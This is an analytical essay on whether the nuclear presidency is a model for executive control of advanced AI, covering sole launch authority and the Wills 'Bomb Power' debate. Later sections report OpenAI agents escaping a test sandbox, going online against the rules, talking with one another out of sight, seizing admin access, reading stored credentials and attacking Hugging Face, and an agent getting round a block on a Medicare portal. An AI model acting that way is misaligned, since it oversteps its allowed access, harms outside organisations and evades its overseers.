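# What the nuclear presidency implies for executive control of advanced AI

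## The nuclear presidency and the three meanings of control

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the president does not need the agreement of Congress, the cabinet, the armed forces or anyone else. Specialists call this power sole authority. The "nuclear presidency" refers to this power and the agencies and secrecy that the government has built around it since 1945.

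Some historians hold that the bomb, and the secret project that produced it, enlarged the presidency as a whole and not just its military side. Advanced AI, meaning the most capable current AI systems and their expected successors, raises a similar question. The answer depends on how presidential control of nuclear weapons came about, which was less planned than one might expect, and on what it means for a president to "control" a technology.

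### From the order of 10 August 1945 to NSC-30

The United States carried out the first atomic bombings under a military directive rather than a presidential launch order. General Leslie Groves, military head of the Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the bomb), drafted the directive of 25 July 1945, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson approved it. Harry Truman, president since April, gave no written approval, according to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, a documentary history site to which the historian Alex Wellerstein contributes. The directive let the air force drop further bombs as soon as the project staff had them ready. Groves later called Truman's part "one of noninterference". On paper, the United States also needed British consent to use the bomb against a third country, under the Quebec Agreement of 1943.

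Truman took personal control over the use of atomic bombs on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki. Groves had reported that a third bomb would be ready for the first good weather after 17 or 18 August. George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, wrote back by hand that no one was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet the same day that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a history and analysis of launch authority, notes that Japan had sent an offer of surrender early that morning, which probably influenced him too. Thomas, who interviewed the historian Wellerstein for the American Institute of Physics, summarises Wellerstein's view that the bombings left Truman deeply averse to the weapon. On either reading, Truman reserved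 the decision for himself in order to stop the bombing.

Congress then put the bomb in civilian hands through the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Truman signed on 1 August. The Act created an Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. Executive Order 9816 (reprinted by PocketLaw) transferred all atomic weapons to the Commission at the end of December. One clause of the Act let the president tell the Commission to give the military weapons for whatever use he thought the country's defence required. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* argues that this clause deals with custody, meaning who physically holds the weapons, and leaves open who may order their use. It therefore rejects the common claim that the clause is the legal basis of sole authority. The difference between custody and authority to order use hardly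 mattered at first, because the military could not drop a bomb it did not have. Early bombs also had no locks, so whoever held one could set it off.

The armed forces still wanted custody of the bomb. In July 1948, weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal raised the issue with Truman, who replied that he did not intend to have "some dashing lieutenant colonel" decide when to use the bomb. A few days later, Truman told a meeting of officials that it was not a military weapon, because it was used to wipe out women, children and unarmed people. He never let the military hold more than nine complete weapons, which went to Guam starting in 1951.

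Until September 1948, no policy document specified who could order an atomic attack. When Army Secretary Kenneth Royall asked for a ruling that May, he mentioned the possibility that the Joint Chiefs of Staff would act on their own initiative. A State Department official found it hard to see where the authority could lie except jointly with the president, the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs, according to The President and the Bomb's *NSC-30, "United States Policy on Atomic Warfare"*. On 16 September the Council adopted the conclusions of NSC-30, a policy paper under which the president would decide on the use of atomic weapons in war when he considered a decision necessary. The paper gave him no rule for making that decision. It recommended against settling beforehand whether or when the country would use the bomb, on the grounds that nobody could foresee the circumstances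 and that any hint of restraint might tempt Moscow.

Legal justifications for sole presidential authority came after the practice and have shifted. In November 1950, after Truman's remarks about using the bomb in Korea had caused alarm, the White House declared that "by law" only the president could authorise its use. The President and the Bomb points out that no statute said so. The Congressional Research Service now derives the authority from the president's constitutional role as Commander in Chief. Congress supplied the custody rules that made presidential control workable in the early years, but sole authority grew out of one president's insistence and a few directives.

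### Custody passes to the military

Under Dwight Eisenhower, the civilian Commission lost most of its weapons to the armed forces. By the spring of 1953 it had already handed over bomb casings and other non-nuclear parts, which were useless by themselves, and on 20 June Eisenhower authorised the transfer of a matching number of nuclear components. *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, an internal account for President Kennedy's national security adviser, describes a last attempt to keep weapons in civilian custody. In December 1954 the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, proposed that it keep custody even of weapons at military bases, but both his own Commission and Eisenhower sided with the Defense Department. The Defense Department's history of weapons custody, which the Nautilus Institute (2015) has put online, dates a period of "split custody" to 1955–57 and full military custody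 of the dispersed weapons to 1958–59.

According to Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, the arsenal held roughly 1,000 bombs in 1953, all but a few dozen in civilian custody. By 1961 it held some 18,000, about nine in ten of them in military custody. Newer bombs had their nuclear cores sealed inside, which made it impractical to store the cores separately, and planners expected that a war would leave no time to hand weapons over to the military.

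Eisenhower also loosened command through pre-delegation, giving commanders advance permission from 1956 to use nuclear weapons if a stated condition arose. The permission at first covered only bombers attacking the United States, and later other major attacks when there was no time or means to reach the president. Standing orders between 1957 and 1968 even called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Lyndon Johnson cut these orders back in 1968. Accounts differ on how quickly the remaining permissions ended. Knight-Boyle describes a steady retreat until the last formal permission ended in 1992, while Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, says that presidents up to Ronald Reagan delegated extensively. From the 1960s onward, engineers fitted the weapons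 with coded locks so that a unit could hold a warhead without being able to fire it.

### From warning to launch order

Under the present system, an alarm from outside starts with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engines almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command; Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning teams judge how likely the attack is to be real, and ground radars can add an independent reading about ten minutes after launch. Officers bring in increasingly senior people until someone asks for the president, though in a sudden massive attack they would probably call the president immediately.

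The president joins an emergency conference over a secure line, and the head of Strategic Command explains the options. A military aide who stays close by carries the "football", a briefcase with prepared strike plans. Knight-Boyle says it also holds communications equipment, but Blair says it does not. The president can pick a plan, ask for a new one if there is time, or wait. To order a strike, he proves his identity with a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The Command Center then turns the order into an encrypted message of roughly 150 characters and broadcasts it straight to the crews. The message contains the plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons.

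Launch crews check the codes in the order against those in their safes. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five two-officer crews. Two crews are enough to launch all 50, so the launch would go ahead even if the other three refused. Nobody can recall a missile after launch, and Blair estimates that as many as 400 could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order and that submarines could fire in about fifteen minutes.

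All of this has to happen before the incoming weapons land, which takes around 30 minutes from Russian territory and perhaps half that from a submarine near the coast. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. Blair estimates six minutes or less in some situations, after a briefing that may last 30 seconds.

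No one else has a vote at any point. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the chain of communication but not the chain of command. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. Blair adds that senior commanders would receive the launch message at the same time as the crews, too late to stop it.

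The president can also start this process when no attack is under way. Former officials whom Knight-Boyle interviewed consider an unprovoked launch order extremely unlikely. Their view carries some weight because they ran parts of the system, but it rests largely on norms that no president has tested. Rudesill argues in *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* that the procedures suit a surprise attack but offer little protection against a reckless president, so he and others want Congress to write rules for them. Existing policy does set one limit, which is that humans must make the decision to launch. Dumbacher, who worked on this commitment in government, explains in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle in 2024.

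The usual defence of sole authority has reversed since Truman, who kept the decision to himself so that nobody would use the bomb in haste. Defenders now value sole authority mainly because one person can act before the missiles land.

### Advanced AI in late 2026

Private companies build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and they compete with Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Xiaomi. To make a model, a company runs an enormous quantity of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts and responds well, then trains it further on particular tasks. The final numbers, called model weights, are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can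 download. Training and running models both require compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them.

AI capability has risen quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures it by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put the figure at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, three years later. METR considers measurements above 16 hours too uncertain with its current tasks. Most of those tasks are software work, so the results are weaker evidence about other professions. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models had written more than 80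 percent of the code it merged in May, though that is the company's own count and code is only one part of research.

Several developers openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Some also aim to build superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. People disagree widely about whether and when either will arrive, but present systems already raise questions of control. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). The company made that decision itself, and no public official had to approve it.

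### Owning, commanding and forbidding

"Executive control" of a technology can mean at least three things. A government may own the technology. The president may command it, deciding when and against whom to use it. Or the president may hold a veto, the power to stop others from building the technology, releasing it or passing it on.

By the end of 1946 Truman had all three kinds of control over the American bomb, though his ownership was qualified. The Atomic Energy Commission owned the weapons and the material for them on behalf of the United States, and the Act let the president dismiss its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, not at will. He commanded the bomb's use through the order of August 1945 and the custody rules, two years before NSC-30 made this formal. The Act also gave him a veto, because he set at least once a year how much fissionable material the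 Commission's plants would make, and the Commission delivered weapons to the armed forces at his direction.

Ownership, command and physical possession are separate kinds of control, although the bomb brought them together early. In July 1945 the government owned the bomb, but the president barely commanded it. In the 1950s physical possession separated from command, which stayed in the White House. An argument that a president will gain one kind of control over AI therefore does not show that he will gain the others.

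For AI the position in October 2026 is very different:

- **Ownership:** private companies own the leading American models and most of the compute behind them.
- **Command of use:** developers and their customers decide what the models do, and the president directs only what federal agencies do with the ones they have.
- **Veto:** no general federal licensing law lets the president block a model's release, and the accord on internal controls and outside auditors that six technology companies signed with Donald Trump in September is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

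All three meanings concern control over AI, which is distinct from the power a president may gain by using it. Suppose federal agencies buy access to a commercial model and use it to examine every tax return, or to draft regulations in days that used to take a staff of lawyers a year. The president's reach would grow even though he owns no models and cannot block their release. Conversely, a president could win a strict veto over new models while the agencies keep working much as before.

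This distinction had little practical importance for the bomb. A nuclear weapon can destroy and threaten, and whoever commands its use holds nearly all the power it confers. But a president who governs with the help of AI may depend on a supplier who can change the model, restrict it or end the contract. The contractors who helped build nuclear warheads never had that kind of power over the warheads in the stockpile.

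## The argument from the bomb to AI, premise by premise

Within two years of taking office, Truman had all three kinds of control over the American bomb. People who expect advanced AI to strengthen the presidency in a similar way rarely spell out their argument, but it needs the following steps:

1. The bomb enlarged presidential power.
2. It did so because of certain features: there was little time to decide, the work was secret, a mistake could be catastrophic, and the state had a monopoly.
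3. Advanced AI shares those features.
4. Nothing in the case of AI offsets them.
5. Therefore advanced AI will enlarge presidential power in the same way.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. If one of them is false, AI may still strengthen the presidency, but the bomb is no longer a reason to expect it.

Everyone agrees that presidents gained the power to order nuclear attacks. The argument is only interesting if the bomb also gave them more power over other things, such as conventional wars, government secrets and Congress. Historians dispute that causal claim.

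### What will happen and what ought to happen

People often conflate this forecast with the claim that AI ought to be under the president's control because the bomb had to be.

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Department of War use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by moving to label the company a supply-chain risk. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Ben Thompson builds on a comparison by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson argues that if a private company had built nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the armed forces, the government would have had every incentive to destroy it. He concludes that the government will not tolerate an independent AI company either if AI becomes as important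 as Amodei expects.

Thompson presents this as a point about power. He separates it from the argument of Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, that elected leaders rather than company executives should decide how the military operates. By the end of the essay he makes both points together, saying that he does not want an executive to decide and that "the ones with guns" would not allow it anyway. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* then summarises Thompson's case as resting on the government being elected and Anthropic not, which is close to the argument Thompson had tried to set aside.

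Luckey's argument supports control by elected officials, but not necessarily by the president. Thompson writes of leaving these decisions to Congress and the president. A statute that set the rules for military AI could provide that control without giving the president new discretion.

The claim about what ought to happen also needs the premise that sole presidential control of the bomb was right. In *Jeremy Bernstein on Garry Wills’ ‘Bomb Power’*, the physicist Bernstein writes that concentrating so much power in one person goes against his democratic instincts, but he cannot think of a better system. He credits this one with letting Truman dismiss General Douglas MacArthur, who wanted to use nuclear weapons against the Chinese during the Korean War. Bernstein is discussing command of a weapon, so his view offers little support for putting a technology with thousands of civilian uses under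 the same person.

### The weapon and the secret project

In *Bomb Power*, the historian Garry Wills (2010) argues that the bomb transformed the presidency. He follows Arthur Schlesinger, whose 1973 book gave the name "imperial presidency" to an office that has outgrown its constitutional checks, above all in war and secrecy. Wills attributes this growth in power to a single cause, the bomb. His thesis has two versions, which he does not always distinguish.

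One version of the argument is about the weapon itself. Officials justified the president's sole authority over it by arguing that a Soviet attack would leave no time to consult anyone. To guard and deliver the bomb, the government built bomber fleets, missile submarines, overseas bases and radar stations, much of it in secret. According to Wills, the habit of acting alone spread to ordinary wars. He says that in 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson warned Truman not to ask Congress for permission to fight in Korea, because asking would weaken the president's authority to act instantly.

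The weapon also brought the president prestige. Wills complains that Americans now treat the president as commander in chief of the whole country, when the Constitution makes him commander only of the armed forces. He puts great weight on a 2008 television interview in which Vice President Dick Cheney, defending the Bush administration's wartime conduct, pointed out that a president ordering a nuclear attack "doesn't have to check with anybody". Stephen Holmes, in the London Review of Books, spells out the reasoning Wills finds in that remark: a president who may kill hundreds of millions of people on his own authority may surely order the torture of a suspect. This argument is bad because one person is allowed to decide about incoming missiles for lack of time, and an interrogation policy can wait for Congress. But officials can act on bad arguments, and Cheney's remark is some evidence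 that at least one did.

The other version concerns the Manhattan Project, which ran in secret on money that Congress had not knowingly approved for it. Wills argues that the project's success made such shortcuts respectable, and that later presidents copied them in covert operations and intelligence work. Secrecy also gave the executive a lasting advantage in debate. Before the Gulf War, Admiral William Crowe, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate committee that sanctions deserved more time. The next day, as Wills tells it, Secretary of State James Baker dismissed Crowe's opinion because he no longer had a security clearance and could not read the cables. That standard would also disqualify nearly every senator and citizen.

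Both versions depend on an emergency that never ended. Wills accepts that earlier presidents suspended parts of the Constitution in wartime, but he says the country usually returned to normal afterwards. After 1945 the Cold War replaced World War II as the emergency, and the emergency powers stayed.

### Whether the bomb was the cause

Steven Aftergood, who reviewed Wills's book for the Federation of American Scientists, objects that Wills never settles what part the bomb played. Wills sometimes treats the Manhattan Project as a model for later officials, sometimes as the origin of everything that followed, and at other times treats the bomb as practically identical with executive power. Aftergood notes that the choice matters for reform. A government can replace an organisational model, but if the bomb is now inseparable from the machinery of government, reform may have to wait until the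 bomb is gone. Wills has said that taking away the bomb is probably the only way to take away bomb power.

As counter-evidence, Aftergood cites an order that Barack Obama issued shortly before the review appeared. It barred indefinite classification and set a four-year deadline for publishing a backlog of 400 million pages. The order does show that secrecy doesn't grow automatically. But it came from a president limiting his own branch, and a later president could withdraw it, so it is weak evidence that anyone else can impose such limits.

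Robert Westbrook, in The Christian Century's *Arming the president*, rejects the claim that the bomb created the national security state. He calls the bomb a synecdoche for that state, a part that stands for the whole. The Pentagon was finished in 1943, two years before Hiroshima. Westbrook traces the national security state to a new idea in the early 1940s, when American policymakers replaced the modest aim of defending the continent with a much broader one called national security. He quotes the argument in NSC-68, a secret strategy paper of 1950, that the United States would have faced disorder among nations even without a Soviet Union. He also finds no evidence for Wills's claim that Truman bypassed Congress over Korea to protect his freedom to use the bomb. Acheson's advice, as Wills reports it, shows a wish to preserve presidential authority, but the bomb isn't needed to explain that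 wish.

These dates weaken the weapon version more than the process version. The Manhattan Project was under way by 1942, and Westbrook grants that it was a proving ground for tight secrecy and wilful executive authority.

The same is true of a timing objection in *Strange Love*, a sympathetic review by the independent scholar Ward Wilson. Wills devotes a chapter to 1947, when Congress and Truman created many of the security institutions, but the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949. Fear of a Soviet nuclear attack can hardly have produced those institutions, and it cannot explain the original claim to sole authority, which Truman made in August 1945. Wills could reply that the secret needed protecting from the start. That reply works, but it depends on the process version.

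Bernstein compares the bomb with wartime radar, which is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. He agrees that the government built the bomb unconstitutionally, because it spent about $2 billion without explicit approval from Congress. Radar was also highly classified. The physicist I. I. Rabi told him that a clearance for radar was harder to get than one for Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, but Bernstein says the government developed radar on the books. So secrecy alone did not force the executive to hide the bomb spending. Bernstein suspects that fear of a German bomb explains the difference. Two projects are a very small sample, but the comparison is some evidence against treating secrecy and lack of accountability as the same thing. He calls Wills's larger attempt to trace later abuses of power to the bomb "procrustean", meaning that Wills forces the facts to fit.

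The main rival explanation for the growth of the presidency is war. Coffey (2011), a former Pentagon and State Department official, accuses Wills of inferring that because the presidency grew after the bomb, it grew because of the bomb. He gives more credit to the Civil War, two world wars and the Great Depression, and quotes Alexander Hamilton's observation that war by its nature strengthens the executive against the legislature. Coffey wants a strong presidency, which colours the review, but his logical point stands. He still has to explain why presidential power did not recede after the Second World War, as it usually had after wars. The Cold War is only a partial explanation, because the government's classification of information grew by 62 percent after the Soviet Union fell, a figure that the Los Angeles Times' *‘Bomb Power’ by Garry Wills* attributes to Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan.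 That secrecy kept growing after the original threat had gone fits Wills's account fairly well.

Paul Boyer, a historian of American nuclear culture, and Holmes both follow Wills in reading the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as giving the president authority over the bomb's use. That reading is doubtful, since the clause they rely on arguably concerns custody. Congress delegated power more clearly in other laws, which were worded so loosely that presidents did not have to seize it. Aftergood corrects Wills on the National Security Act of 1947, which did not define covert action. It left the Central Intelligence Agency to carry out "such other functions and duties" as the executive might direct, and Congress did not define covert action in statute until 1991. In 2002, as Powers (2010) recounts in a mostly favourable essay on Wills, Congress let George W. Bush use force over Iraq "as he determines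 to be necessary and appropriate".

The premise does not hold in its broad form. In The American Scholar's *The Imbalance of Power*, Boyer points to the growth of federal regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency, which had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Powers notes that Truman failed when he tried to draft striking railway workers in 1946 and to nationalise the steel mills in 1952, so having the bomb did not give him control of the economy. Asked at the Carnegie Council whether the shift began in the nineteenth century, Wills himself conceded some continuity and placed the sharp break in foreign policy and war. A narrower claim is defensible. The bomb gave presidents one enormous new power, and the secrecy around it probably helped them act abroad without Congress.

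### What the explanations predict for AI

If nuclear weapons themselves concentrated power in the presidency, the sign that AI might do the same would be an AI capability that only the president may use and may have to use within minutes. Federal agencies that buy access to commercial models give him no such capability, however good the models are.

In the process version, the organisation of AI development matters more than the technology. A classified government project with hidden funding and a handful of briefed legislators could weaken Congress even if its models were mediocre, while brilliant models that companies sell openly would not have the same effect. Bernstein's radar example suggests that funding is especially important, because Congress can oversee a secret project reasonably well if it has knowingly voted the funds and some of its members know what the money buys.

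If war, rather than the bomb, enlarged the presidency, then AI matters mostly because it might start or prolong a conflict. A long confrontation with China could expand the office's power even if AI played little part in it, and advanced AI might change the office little in a peaceful decade.

If the cause was delegation, Congress chooses the outcome, and no property of AI settles it in advance. The evidence would be in whether the wording of an AI law lets the president act as he thinks necessary, or sets conditions, requires reports and expires on a fixed date. Legislators make this choice under pressure, though. Holmes argues that many aggressive Cold War policies came from presidents trying to avoid looking weak to Congress and voters.

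Fear of what others might do with a technology can also increase a president's power. Holmes thinks the authority to launch nuclear weapons has been of little practical use to presidents, and that after September 2001 the bomb mattered because terrorists might get one. Powers describes the 2002 resolution as a chain of frightening "ifs" about Iraqi nuclear weapons, which turned out not to exist. By analogy, a president could gain power from AI systems he neither owns nor commands if the public is frightened enough of them.

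These explanations are compatible, and one case is not enough to determine how much each contributed. Outside launch authority, delegation probably has the firmest support, because anyone can read the statutes. It does not explain the Korean War, which Truman entered without asking Congress for authorization.

### Learning from a case that does not match

Researchers have compared AI with nuclear technology many times, mostly to answer other questions. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to give advice about AI. She searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language articles and reports, then checked the reference lists of those she selected. She excluded works that did not engage seriously with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending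 existing agreements to particular uses of AI.

She sorts the works into four problem areas:

- **Early development and governance:** how scientists and governments handled nuclear technology in its first years, including the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control.
- **International security:** arms races, deterrence and rivalry between great powers.
- **International institutions and agreements:** above all whether AI needs a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites.
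- **Domestic safety regulation:** lessons from nuclear power stations, aviation and similar industries about audits, liability and incident reports.

None of these areas concerns how a technology shifts power between a president and a legislature. Even the domestic one is about regulators and companies. The closest any reviewed work comes is Zaidi and Dafoe's warning that secrecy can damage deliberation within organisations. The gap partly reflects Hatz's listed search keywords, which include "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation" but nothing about executive power or launch authority. Work on that subject does exist. Rozenshtein's lecture on AI and the presidency, *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), opens with Schlesinger's book. But the international focus has continued. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses the nuclear comparison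 partly because rival superpowers left a long record of agreements that each could verify.

Hatz argues that many uses of the nuclear analogy do not depend on close similarity between the technologies, in reply to critics who usually say they are too different. Researchers can adapt concepts such as deterrence from nuclear history and learn from it what to avoid. The history also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because statesmen once took equally radical ones seriously. Differences can be instructive too, since working out why an IAEA for AI would struggle to inspect software teaches researchers something about AI.

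This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does little to support the argument from the bomb to AI. That argument is a forecast, and it depends on AI resembling the bomb in whatever respect made presidents stronger. If private ownership turns out to block the effect, we will have learned from the comparison that the forecast is wrong. Warnings drawn from nuclear history also depend on some similarity. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. Their advice against similar AI proposals is sound only if today's rivals would react in the same way.

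A warning needs less evidence than a forecast. Someone who wants Congress to insist on open budgets for a government AI project only has to show that hidden funding is a realistic danger, and the Manhattan Project is evidence of that. Predicting a stronger presidency requires showing that the danger is likely to occur and that nothing will offset it.

Hatz also repeats two cautions from the works she reviewed, that history offers no direct counterfactuals and that there was only one nuclear revolution. The features in the argument's second premise arrived together, along with a world war and then the Cold War, so we cannot tell from the American record alone which of them mattered. The best available substitute is to look for cases where one feature was present without the others. Radar, for example, was secret but properly funded.

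Similarity in importance is not enough either. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* finds the comparison compelling if superintelligence gives its first owner a "wonder weapon", but warns that the comparison may exaggerate how immediate the effects would be. A technology could matter as much as the bomb even if its effects unfolded over many years, which would give Congress time it did not have in August 1945.

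## Speed: which AI decisions leave no time for deliberation

Defenders of sole authority base their case on the short flight time of missiles. An attack from Russia would leave about half an hour to respond, and perhaps less than ten minutes of that to decide. Congress cannot meet that quickly, and the cabinet probably can't either, so defenders conclude that one person must be able to decide alone.

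This argument covers only part of nuclear policy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), the retired general Jack Shanahan points out that leaders have only minutes to decide whether to launch on warning of an attack, but may have days or weeks in other crises. New weapons could shorten the time further. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) puts the traditional window for verifying an attack and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. Hypersonic glide weapons cut that to under ten minutes, because they steer around sensors and get much closer before anyone detects them.

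Speed is therefore an argument for a single decider only when one person has time to think but a group doesn't have time to consult. Most decisions about AI either allow enough time for a group to decide, such as a week, or too little for any human to decide, such as one second.

### How long each decision can wait

The rough estimates below assume that someone has already noticed the problem.

| Decision | Time before delay does serious harm | Who can act in that time |
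|---|---|---|
| Answering an automated cyberattack | Seconds | Software that follows rules set in advance |
| *For comparison: launching nuclear weapons on warning* | *Minutes* | *The president* |
| Cutting off a misbehaving AI system | Minutes to days | The operator's on-call staff, then its managers |
| Stopping a training run | Days | Company executives, or a regulator with standing powers |
| Approving a model's release | Weeks | A regulator, with time for outside testing |
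| Authorising a national AI project | Months | Congress and the president |

Software already makes the fastest of these decisions, which come too quickly for anyone to refer to the White House. According to Rozenshtein, automated systems at the federal cybersecurity agency block more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year, or over 30 a second.

Releasing a model and starting a national AI project are among the least urgent decisions. A company that waits three weeks to release a model loses sales and perhaps falls behind a rival. The delay does little harm to anyone else if the company keeps the model contained, so there would be time for even a 30-day review before release. A national AI project, in which the government would own, direct or merge the development of the most advanced AI, would take time to set up because it needs money, sites and staff. Congress and Truman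 took almost a year after Hiroshima to settle who would run the American nuclear programme. Fear of a rival could make the government hurry, but a delay of a few minutes would not change the outcome.

Shutting down a misbehaving AI system comes closest to the nuclear case, because it may have to happen within minutes. But the company running the system controls the shutdown, so a president who wanted one would first have to learn of the problem and then call the company.

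### Two incidents in 2026

OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' computers twice in the summer of 2026. Both incidents involved AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In June, an agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, but this came to light much later. In July, agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

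| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Target discovers it | Between 11 and 13 July (accounts differ) | Only after OpenAI's notice |
| OpenAI discovers it | 19–20 July | August |
| OpenAI tells the target | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 24 September, by the prime minister |
| Response | OpenAI starts stopping the tests on 19 July and ends training of the main model on 25 July | Taskforce and forensic investigation by 24 September, parliamentary hearing on 6 October |

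The July attack began during a test of hacking ability, which OpenAI ran with some of its usual safeguards off. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped from their isolated test environment through a server that supplied them with software packages. They then searched the internet for material that would help them pass the test and inferred that Hugging Face might have it.

In the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, individual steps came far too quickly for anyone to approve them. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a forensic reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. The count includes a first stage in which the agents worked through other organisations' computers. Once the agents could run commands on a single Hugging Face server,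 they gained administrative access across several groups of the company's machines in less than 13 hours. Still, the whole campaign lasted more than four days, and the warnings had begun weeks earlier.

Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet against the rules and exchange messages with other agents on an improvised message board. On 27 June, responders investigating a security alert found agents probing the internal network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The package server went down on 4 July, and responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July, and early the next day agents were on the internet again. The managers responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the message board was. OpenAI concedes that some of these early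 signs could have led it to act sooner.

On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 entries in a store of OpenAI's passwords and keys and took full control of one of the machines that ran their test environment. Stopping the tests sooner would have prevented some of this. Engineers with access to the system were the people who could have done that, and requiring them to consult the president would only have slowed them down.

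Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that used AI to sift security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to earlier that week. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests it was detected on 11 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so the weekend timing may have delayed its response by some hours.

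Hugging Face also lost time when it first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. Their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from a hacker, so they blocked the attacker's commands from being processed. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model on its own computers, which completed in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Having such a model ready probably speeds up a response more than moving the decision to a higher official would.

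### Twelve weeks before Canberra knew

The OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when it was blocked from some information on the Medicare portal and found a way around the block. The files it reached held aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent opened patient records. Australia's Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

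OpenAI learned of the access in August, while reviewing past training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay when he made the breach public. He also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Albanese announced the breach two weeks after OpenAI's email, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts reveal delays by officials in Canberra.

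Parliament was comparatively quick. Its inquiry into AI questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, 12 days after the announcement. The hearing came 110 days after the breach, and OpenAI had told no one in the government for the first 84 of those days. Kwon apologised and promised that the company would give notice immediately in future, even if it has only partial information.

Nobody had to wait for a legislature before stopping an agent in either incident. Most of the delay came from OpenAI, which misjudged early warnings in one incident and took weeks to notice and then report the breach in the other. A president with sole authority over AI would have had nothing to decide during that time, because nobody had told him about the incidents.

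Legislators still bear some responsibility. A strict legal duty to report breaches promptly could have shortened the Australian delay, and Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would support one. Reviews before release would have been less useful, because the Medicare agent ran on an unreleased model and OpenAI never intended to release the research model that carried out most of the July attack. Two incidents at one company, neither catastrophic, can't establish what would happen in a worse case. They do suggest that early detection and reporting come first, because no one can make a quick decision about an incident they don't know about.

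### When even the president is too slow

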